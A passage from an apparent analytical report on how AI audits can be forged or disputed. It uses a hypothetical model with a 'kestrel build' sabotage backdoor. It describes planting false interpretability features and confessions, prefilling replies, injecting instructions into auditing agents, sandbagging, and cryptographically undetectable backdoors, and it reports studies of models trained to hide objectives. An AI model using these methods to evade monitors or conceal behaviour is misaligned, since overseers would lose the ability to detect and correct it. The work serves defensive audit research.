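The same rule applies to everything else the analysis uses. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests an audit that compares a model's weights with those of a reference model to detect whether someone has removed its ability to refuse harmful requests. Naming an already altered model as the reference defeated the audit without any training, so the paper concludes that the reference must be authenticated by a hash signed by the publisher or by hardware that certifies the model's origin. An accuser could also supply a reference that makes an ordinary model look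 altered. Autoencoders and probes need verified hashes as well.

Audits also need to record inputs. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a suite for auditing models' internals, stores a hash of each exact input, which links the model's answer to the internal reading from the same run. This would stop an accuser from presenting a harmless prompt with a reading taken from a different prompt.

### Testing new inputs and other tools

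A hash doesn't help if the accuser chose the inputs, so the judge should test inputs that the accuser hasn't seen. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks the evidence for a feature's label. Selected examples that activate the feature are weak evidence. Correct predictions of when it activates on unseen texts are stronger evidence, especially if the texts include near misses. A "deception" feature, for example, should activate when a model lies but not when it summarises a novel about a liar.

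Another useful test is to reword the accuser's prompts. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, overlap with the original features fell by about 30 per cent, but the strongest features they had selected never switched off and the weakest never switched on. As with triggers, a reading that disappears after such a small change may have come from a search for prompts that produce it. New inputs don't expose altered weights, though, because the false readings can carry over to them. Heo and colleagues' false heat maps also appeared on pictures they had not used for fine-tuning.

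The judge can also compare tools, but two tools that rely on similar calculations may fail together. When Heo and colleagues altered VGG19 to swap its LRP maps for two objects, the Grad-CAM maps also swapped in 96.5 per cent of cases. Altering ResNet50 to fool Grad-CAM had no such effect on LRP. A probe that reads activations directly is a better check on a sparse autoencoder, since Li and colleagues' one-token changes barely affected the probes. A forger who knows which tools the judge will use can try to fool all of them, as Nanfack and colleagues did with feature images.

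An accuser can run many interpretability tools and publish only the most incriminating results, as with backdoor scanners, so the judge should ask for every result. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem with explanations that tell a person what would have changed a decision. Several explanations may be valid, and whoever provides them can pick the one that best serves their interests.

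### Switching the feature off

If a feature really causes bad behaviour, removing it should change the behaviour. This test is stronger than a label, but it has to separate the feature's effect from damage done by the tool. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing the activations by

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the list of feature strengths with the suspect feature set to zero. This keeps the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. It would also help to expose a decoder like Ahlers and colleagues'. If the auditor changes no features, z′ equals z, so h′ equals h and the model runs as if the autoencoder weren't there. The "Hello World" line would disappear. The formula doesn't make a tampered decoder safe, because D still determines what happens once the auditor does change a feature.

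*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false features that pass intervention tests. In one example, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether a noun is singular or plural. The model's activations also differ between "man" and "woman", but that difference has no effect on the verb. By combining the activation directions for number and gender, an experimenter can make the noun's gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

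The same trick could frame Northgate. Let u be a direction in which Heron's activations differ depending on whether the prompt contains "kestrel build". Let v be an unrelated direction that makes Heron omit the password check if someone pushes the activations along it. Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the phrase shifts the activations by an amount d along u and not at all along v. The accuser picks the direction halfway between them, w = (u + v)/√2, and copies only the w part of the activations from a prompt with the phrase into a prompt without it. The activations then change by

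(d u · w) w = (d/2)(u + v)

Half of the shift now also goes along v, and Heron omits the password check. The accuser can claim to have found the internal feature through which the phrase causes sabotage, although the phrase on its own never moves the activations along v.

Sutter and colleagues found such features in trained language models performing grammar and two-digit addition tasks. A standard search method found them without anyone trying to cheat, so an honest auditor could make the same mistake.

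The judge should first add the phrase to ordinary prompts without intervening in the model. If Heron's programs stay the same, the supposed feature doesn't explain anything Heron does. If they change, the judge can remove only the u part and see whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues, the test isn't conclusive, because Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so removing a feature it uses may change nothing.

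## False confessions and misled auditing agents

An auditor can also ask a model whether it has a hidden behaviour. Asking takes minutes, and the model might name a trigger that nobody could guess. A model that has a hidden behaviour may deny it, so most researchers have worked on getting models to admit more. An innocent developer has to worry about the opposite error, a *false confession*, in which a model says it has a hidden behaviour that it does not have.

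### Training models to report on themselves

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully admits or confirms what it did. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the aim confidential. When asked about hidden objectives, the fine-tuned model nearly always confessed, while the original model always denied having any. In control runs without a secret aim, the fine-tuned model confessed at most 1 per cent of the time.

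That low rate may not hold for backdoors, because the model could read the secret aim in its system prompt but cannot look up what its weights contain. Li and colleagues also found that the model reported its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. An auditor who questions Heron through somebody else's service could therefore get a confession that accurately describes the operator's hidden instructions but has nothing to do with how Northgate trained the model.

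OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method, in which the model writes a second output that training rewards only for honesty. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in about 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure does not include false confessions.

Two methods from 2026 target behaviours in a model's weights using an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that an auditor attaches to the finished model. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models that were not used to train it, including the 56 test models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built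 for *AuditBench* (2026), all trained to deny their behaviours.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a new adapter, called SAR, for each suspect model. They measure how the model's activations on its fine-tuning data differ from those on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. They compare both adapters on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which has no hidden behaviour.

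| Method and test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on admitted errors, GPT-4.1 | F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, which combines the share of secret aims caught with the share of confessions that were true | 0 to 1% in runs without a secret aim |
| Introspection adapter, AuditBench | Right at least once on 50 of 56 models | "High" on the original Llama model |
| Introspection adapter, Qwen3-14B | Right at least once in five tries on 39% of questions | 59% of answers described a wrong behaviour |
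| SAR, Qwen3-14B | Right at least once in five tries on 66% of questions | 29% of answers described a wrong behaviour |

The Qwen figures pool all eight versions. On the innocent one, most of the introspection adapter's wrong answers were invented quirks. Shenoy and colleagues report the same problem with the original Llama model, for which their adapter often described behaviours from its training examples. They also looked for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. Confessions to sandbagging appeared in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that did sandbag, only about twice the 15.8 per cent for models that had other faults but did not sandbag.

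SAR's training questions include "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", and the supplied answer begins with "Yes". An adapter trained to complete admissions will probably produce an admission for any model, so an auditor should ignore the "yes" and judge only the details that follow.

Because SAR depends on fine-tuning data, an accuser might give the auditor false data. One experiment suggests that this would often fail. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters at five stages as a model learned to answer in French after a trigger, using the same data each time. The model reported the behaviour on at most 8 per cent of questions before it had learned it, and on more than half afterwards. They tested only one behaviour.

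### Llama's false confessions

Some models confess falsely without any adapter. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked ordinary models 40 direct questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 8 of the 40 questions (20 per cent) for each of three traits, which were deliberately fabricating sources on AI safety, secretly protecting animals and flattering researchers at Anthropic. It confessed on 7 (17.5 per cent) for promoting itself. Two newer Qwen models with 27 billion weights confessed on none or one of the 40 questions per trait (0 to 2.5 per cent). As with scanner results, an accuser could publish Llama's confessions and leave out its far more numerous denials.

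In a separate set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's answers depended on the wording. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". On 11 questions about sandbagging, it falsely confessed three times and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B six times, while three models from Google and OpenAI never did. Both Llama models answered no when asked if anyone had trained them to attack humanity, so they were not just saying yes to everything.

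Cooney and colleagues attribute the errors to Llama's limited ability to introspect. But Llama is also older and weaker than the two Qwen models, which can reason before they answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The Qwen models may also have learned to deny such accusations whether or not they are true. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced what small open models say about being conscious back to their training data. The standard denial was almost absent from the web text they learned from first, but common in the small, curated set of example conversations used later. Šekrst argues that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. If that also holds for hidden behaviours, Qwen's denials are no more reliable than Llama's confessions.

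Even a sincere and detailed self-description may not be specific to the model that gives it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' self-predictions matched it better, at 0.35. A model's self-predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted the behaviour of other models.

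The models also described themselves too favourably, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama's confessions go against that tendency, so they may not be typical. But if a model's description of itself fits competing models just as well, that description is not evidence against its developer in particular. An auditor should put the same questions to models that nobody suspects, as when asking a model its name.

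### Planting a confession

A forger with Heron's weights could fine-tune a copy to confess, perhaps using a few hundred conversations in which someone asks about hidden behaviour and Heron's replies state that it leaves out password checks when it reads "kestrel build". Li and colleagues needed only 770 examples to change what a model admits, although they trained it to tell the truth. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer made models describe their behaviours 2.4 times as often. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such methods can plant a convincing confession in a model that lacks the behaviour.

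The official hash would expose an altered copy, so a more careful forger would try to influence the original through its training data. The example conversations that Šekrst examined would be the best target, because they are few and shape how a model talks about itself. Public web pages are easier to reach, but using them could backfire. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the *AuditBench* models on documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed a particular behaviour, with 40,000 documents for each behaviour. These models often confessed to the behaviour until further training taught them not to, but they also began to behave as the documents described. Someone who publishes many reports of sabotage by Heron might therefore cause Heron to commit sabotage, which would make its confession true.

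The questioner can also supply most of the confession by *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply, as in fake transcripts. One example in *AuditBench* asks about hidden instructions and starts the reply with a private note about "concealed instructions regarding". The model has to finish the sentence somehow, and if a screenshot doesn't mark the supplied words, the result looks like an accidental admission.

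A model's confession, like an interpretability reading, should carry very little weight if it concerns something that never affects the model's answers, such as a secret loyalty, because no behavioural test can confirm it.

### How AuditBench tests auditing agents

AI systems called *auditing agents* increasingly investigate other models and report what they find. *AuditBench* measures how well these agents perform with different tools. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught every behaviour both through example conversations and through invented documents, and combined each method with each of two kinds of training against confessing.

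The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chats with the target, can use one additional tool and submits up to ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. Another model then decides whether any guess is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
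| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read the target's activations, such as sparse autoencoders, helped with some models but never matched the best batch methods. The introspection adapter scored 59 per cent on an earlier version of the benchmark, so this result is not evidence that it beats the 58.0 per cent in the table.

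The last row of the table gives a measured case of false confessions misleading an auditing agent. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

### Why success on AuditBench does not protect innocent models

*AuditBench* also has a simpler test, in which a model reads a tool's output once and lists ten possible behaviours. The prompt includes the words "There IS a planted quirk" and an instruction to find it. The full agent gets the same message at the start and in every reminder, along with advice to keep searching even if it feels certain. All 56 targets do have a planted quirk, and the message is reasonable for comparing tools, but the agent never has to decide whether a target has a quirk at all.

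The scoring has the same limitation. A run succeeds if one of its ten guesses is correct, and wrong guesses are not penalized, so a successful audit can contain nine false accusations. Some of the extra guesses may be right, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove whatever quirks Llama already had. But if someone gave the agent the same instructions and a version of Heron with no quirk to find, the agent would have every reason to submit ten guesses and no way to report that it had found nothing.

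In a later quality check, few odd findings survived repetition. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI model search 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. They could reliably reproduce only one, in which a target finished its answer and then made up the user's reply. They traced it to a mistake in their own training data, corrected the data and retrained the models. When they repeated the prompts for the other flagged behaviours, those behaviours reappeared in less than 1 per cent of about 17,000 attempts.

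Anthropic's results for earlier agents are also mostly about detection. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, and that 88 per cent of the tests written by another agent measured what they were supposed to. Because the rest did not, a developer accused on the basis of an agent-written test has reason to ask to see it.

Anthropic has also run a blind audit that included clean models. A human auditor working with an agent had to identify which of five models Anthropic had trained to sabotage work inside the company. Three had been, and the other two were clean. This design tests for false accusations, but two clean models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. There appears to be no published rate for an auditing agent tested on a large number of clean models.

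### Documents that mislead an agent

A forger could also mislead the auditing agent instead of tampering with the model. Auditing agents read the model's replies, reports from other tools and sometimes files, and any of these may contain planted text. A forged "previous audit" could state that Heron sabotages login pages. A planted file could also contain a command, such as one to rate the model as dangerous. If the agent obeys, the forger has succeeded at *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read.

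*AuditBench* offers indirect evidence that documents can steer an investigation. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that did not. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never raised. Agents with summaries found excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs, compared with 60.

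These summaries described real conversations, and the experiment measured missed behaviours, not false accusations. A forged report might have a weaker effect if the agent tested its claims and found nothing. But an agent that already believes a fault exists, and asks fewer questions of its own, is less able to notice a forgery.

*AuditBench* instructs the agent to record, for each suspected behaviour, the trigger, exact quotations from the target and similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour. These records are a useful safeguard because an accused developer can rerun the prompts on the official model. The developer can also ask for a second audit by an agent that has not seen the suspicious document. If only the agent that read the document reports sabotage, and its prompts produce none on the official model, the document probably caused the accusation.

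## Discrediting auditors and dismissing true findings as planted

In the attacks described so far, the forger wants people to believe the audit, but sometimes he gains more by discrediting it. He can trick an auditor into publishing a false finding and then expose the mistake. A guilty developer can also dismiss a true finding by claiming that somebody fabricated the evidence.

### Baiting an auditor

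Journalists have already faced attempts to discredit them with planted stories. In November 2017 a woman told The Washington Post that Roy Moore, then a candidate for the US Senate, had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. The newspaper had already published other women's accusations against Moore, so her story seemed plausible. But the company she named as her employer had no record of her, and reporters found a web page in her name about moving to New York to work in conservative media. They later saw her walk into the office of Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover stings on news organisations. The Post published an account of the sting. If it had printed her story, Moore's defenders could have used it to discredit the other accusations.

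An AI auditor could fall for the same trick. Suppose Northgate fears that an auditor is about to find a real fault in Heron. An ally of Northgate sends her a "leaked" copy with an obvious backdoor. After she publishes her finding, Northgate uses the official hash to show that the copy is not its release. Customers will be slow to believe her next report on Heron, even if it is right.

Someone could discredit an auditor without planting a backdoor. They could fine-tune a clean model at the kind of low learning rate that misled Khilar's test of weights, submit it to an auditor who relies on that test, and publish the training records after she reports a backdoor.

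Honest testers also give auditors clean models, as Anthropic did in its blind audit of five models. Those auditors knew that some models might be clean, and nobody published their guesses as accusations. An auditor who takes many such tests and publishes her false-positive rate is harder to discredit. If the rate is 2 per cent and she has examined 150 clean models, readers should expect about three false alarms, so a baiter who exposes one of them has not shown that she is less accurate than she reported.

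The simplest defence is to treat a leaked file as a lead and repeat the test on a copy from the developer's official channel. This doesn't help an auditor who works inside the company, because the developer supplies the files and much of the other evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. For many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

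Even an honest developer can pass on a mistake. When METR (2026) reviewed a later risk report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An auditor who had repeated the summary without checking it would have shared the blame.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described how a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that realistic fake video and audio exist. They called this benefit the *liar's dividend* and argued that it grows as the public learns more about fakes. The same could happen with AI audits, since every published method of forging a backdoor helps a guilty developer claim that a real one was planted.

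Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. The researchers invented responses from the politician and randomly varied which one participants saw. In some, the politician claimed the story was misinformation and that nobody could know what was true. In others, he blamed his opponents and appealed to his supporters' loyalty. Comparison groups saw other responses, such as an apology, or none.

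Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician when participants read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little effect when participants saw a video. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

Most evidence about AI models is text or numbers, so the results for written reports are more relevant here. But the participants were judging politicians, and a company's security staff might react differently to a technical report they can check. The advantage of video may also have shrunk, because Schiff and colleagues did their experiments before convincing fake video became easy to make.

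A developer that calls a finding planted is making its own accusation, and a judge can ask for details. Northgate should be able to identify the altered file, hidden instruction or poisoned page. It is also in the best position to let the judge test the official weights. Refusing to do so doesn't prove guilt, since Northgate may have refused because the weights are valuable, but it leaves the claim of fabrication unsupported.

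### The New York Times and OpenAI

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages almost word for word. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using deceptive prompts and tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had only used the product to look for evidence of copying, with prompts that quoted the beginnings of the articles.

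OpenAI did not deny that its model could produce such passages. It had called this kind of copying a rare bug it was trying to eliminate.

The number of attempts has little bearing on whether the model had memorised the articles. The prompts contained the openings but not the passages that followed. If a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, it would match 100 words in a row with a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Tens of thousands of attempts would still be very unlikely to produce a match. The number of attempts is relevant to estimating how often customers receive copied text. If the 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5 per cent, using prompts written to elicit copied text.

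In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed without deciding whether the newspaper's examples were representative of ordinary use. The newspaper and other publishers then sought 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, partly to answer the charge that they had manufactured their evidence. If ordinary users received copied passages in one conversation in a million, a random sample of that size would include about 20 cases. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, when the court had still not ruled on that question.

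Accusers can also withhold their failed tests. In a separate suit by book authors in California, OpenAI asked for the authors' unsuccessful tests as well as those in their complaint. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled in August 2024 that the authors' lawyers could withhold the tests they had not used, because the choice of prompts revealed the lawyers' legal thinking. That rule protects litigants, but an auditor who withheld failed tests on the same grounds would invite suspicion that she had picked only the examples that supported her claim.

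### X and Media Matters

On 16 November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the US media, published screenshots of adverts for Apple, IBM and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on the social network X. Several large advertisers stopped advertising there, and X sued Media Matters within days.

X claimed that Media Matters had engineered the pairings. X's complaint said the group used an account old enough to bypass an advert filter for new users, followed only 30 accounts, which belonged to extremists or big brands, and refreshed the page until the adverts appeared. X counted fewer than 50 advert views beside the posts in the report, out of 5.5 billion advert views on the site that day. Media Matters stood by its report and said that X was trying to silence a critic.

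X accepts in its complaint that its system displayed the adverts where the screenshots show them. The report was partly a response to a claim by X's chief executive that brands were protected from appearing next to such content. One real example disproves that claim, but it doesn't show that ordinary users saw such pairings. A reader who knew nothing about the account could easily have assumed they did.

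In Texas, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit in August 2024. At that stage he had to take X's allegations as true, so his ruling did not confirm them. The Texas attorney general had also opened a fraud investigation into Media Matters over the alleged manipulation. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that blocked his demand for the group's documents, finding that he had probably acted in retaliation for its reporting. X's suit was still pending at the end of 2025.

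### Objections to elicited evidence

OpenAI and X both used the language of fabrication for what was mainly a complaint about selection. Behaviour that a tester provokes can be real without being typical, and neither fact shows that anyone invented it. An accused developer might raise any of these objections to a transcript:

| Objection | If it is true | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
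| Our model never wrote this | The transcript is a fabrication | A signed copy of the exchange, or repeated tests on the official model |
| You altered the model or left out part of the prompt | The output is real, but the report misstates its cause | The file's hash and the complete conversation |
| You needed thousands of attempts | The behaviour is real but rare | A count of all attempts, including failures |
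| Nobody normally writes such a prompt | The behaviour is real but may not affect ordinary users | A random sample of ordinary conversations |

Few programmers will ever type "kestrel build", which is a good answer to the charge that Heron often threatens its customers. But it does little to rebut the charge that Heron has a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the phrase needs to get it into a program only once.

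### Who may publish, redact or delay

Some auditors now work inside the companies they assess. They see better evidence than outsiders do, but the company may stop them from publishing it. Readers then have less reason to believe the auditors' findings, whether alarming or reassuring.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom. A month later Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. A witness could help refute a later claim that an evaluator had planted evidence, but would also give a guilty company early warning.

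Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it also decides what belongs in them.

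A review published five days later still followed older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and their conclusions did not change. That supports this review, but a veto makes published reviews less reliable as a general picture, because readers never see the ones a company blocks.

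In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The table gives the terms for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI and for METR at Anthropic. Apollo's terms come from its statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

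| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November reports | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said |
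| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The right to disclose redactions proved important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their work. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

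Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule can keep a true allegation out of the report, but it also helps keep out false stories that an employee with a grudge could tell Apollo. When OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo's right to report the refusal reduces the harm.

Narrow access also causes problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)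 reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Apollo finds nothing wrong, readers will need to know how little of the training it saw.

Financial ties to the company being audited can also make an auditor easier to discredit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

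A delay before publication can help both innocent and guilty developers. The principles OpenAI published in September ask for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also provides for advance notice of security vulnerabilities when this is likely to reduce harm. During that time, an innocent developer can point out that the auditor tested an altered copy, but a guilty one can replace the model and then announce that nobody can reproduce the finding. The auditor should therefore secure her evidence before notifying the company.

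### Records that defend a finding

An auditor needs records that answer both the charge of fabrication and the charge of selection. These would cover the disputes described above:

- The file's hash, where it came from and who supplied it. For a model on the developer's servers, she needs the version name, the time and any signed replies.
- Every prompt in full, including hidden instructions, settings and any words she supplied at the start of a reply.
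- The software around the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes reports.
- All attempts, including failures, and how she found the prompt. Media Matters could have avoided much of the argument by describing its account and how often it refreshed the page.
- Results from the same tests on models that nobody suspects.
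- The origin of each piece of evidence. METR's separation of internal documents, written answers and interviews lets a reader see which claims rest on the company's word.
- Refused requests, redactions and changes made after the company read a draft.

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report is a good model for the last item. METR published both the original review and an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic softened the review can compare the two versions.

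Some records will contain trade secrets or a working trigger that an attacker could use. In those cases, the auditor can publish a hash of the full results file and deposit the file with someone both sides trust. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the organisation under assessment, so a court or an outside custodian would be a better choice for a finding that OpenAI disputes.

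## Commitments, signatures and training records

Records can protect accused developers as well as auditors. Northgate could let experts examine Heron's weights for months, but if they found no backdoor, its accusers could still say the experts had missed it. Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that such an examination could miss.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

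*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways for a dishonest trainer to hide a backdoor in a classifier. One adds a signature check to an existing model. The altered network treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature, and gives the trainer's chosen answer whenever the signature is valid. The trainer can insert a valid signature by changing small details, such as the last digits of a loan amount. Someone who can only send queries cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. However, an expert who has the weights may notice the part that checks signatures.

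The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. The doctored numbers look random, and telling them from honestly drawn ones would require solving a high-dimensional lattice problem that cryptographers assume is infeasible. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problem.

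This network has only one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoor would survive ordinary network training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without k can find even stronger ways to manipulate the answer. Showing that the answer flips would therefore not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.

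Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works in deeper networks and avoids this weakness. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer alters only the random numbers in the first layer to obtain a secret z such that x and x + z give almost the same output for every x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. Revealing z would therefore identify whoever chose the random numbers, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using z as proof of who trained a model.

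Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted a similar backdoor in two widely used types of image classifier. None of the five defences they tried could neutralise it without ruining the model. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can detect it. They also found that clean models already contain internal directions that an attacker could use in this way, which makes planted backdoors even harder to distinguish from natural ones.

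For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a stronger assumption and requires even honest developers to scramble their models' code. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. There appears to be no working example of a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model trained in the usual way.

Someone who can only poison public data probably can't plant a backdoor with a cryptographic lock, so finding one would suggest that whoever planted it controlled more than a few public documents. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four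 language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the models learned it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. The result doesn't help anyone find an unknown backdoor, because the defender needs examples of its triggers.

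Without a test, a developer that wants to establish its innocence must show how it made the model. An accuser can't use the lack of a test as evidence, since it applies equally to every developer.

### Committing to the training data

Northgate could begin by committing to Heron's training data before training starts. It would hash each document, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained, forming a *Merkle tree*. With a billion documents, Northgate could later prove that a particular one was in the set by revealing it and about 30 hashes. If it had sorted the document hashes before pairing them, it could also prove that a file was absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the file's hash would fall between.

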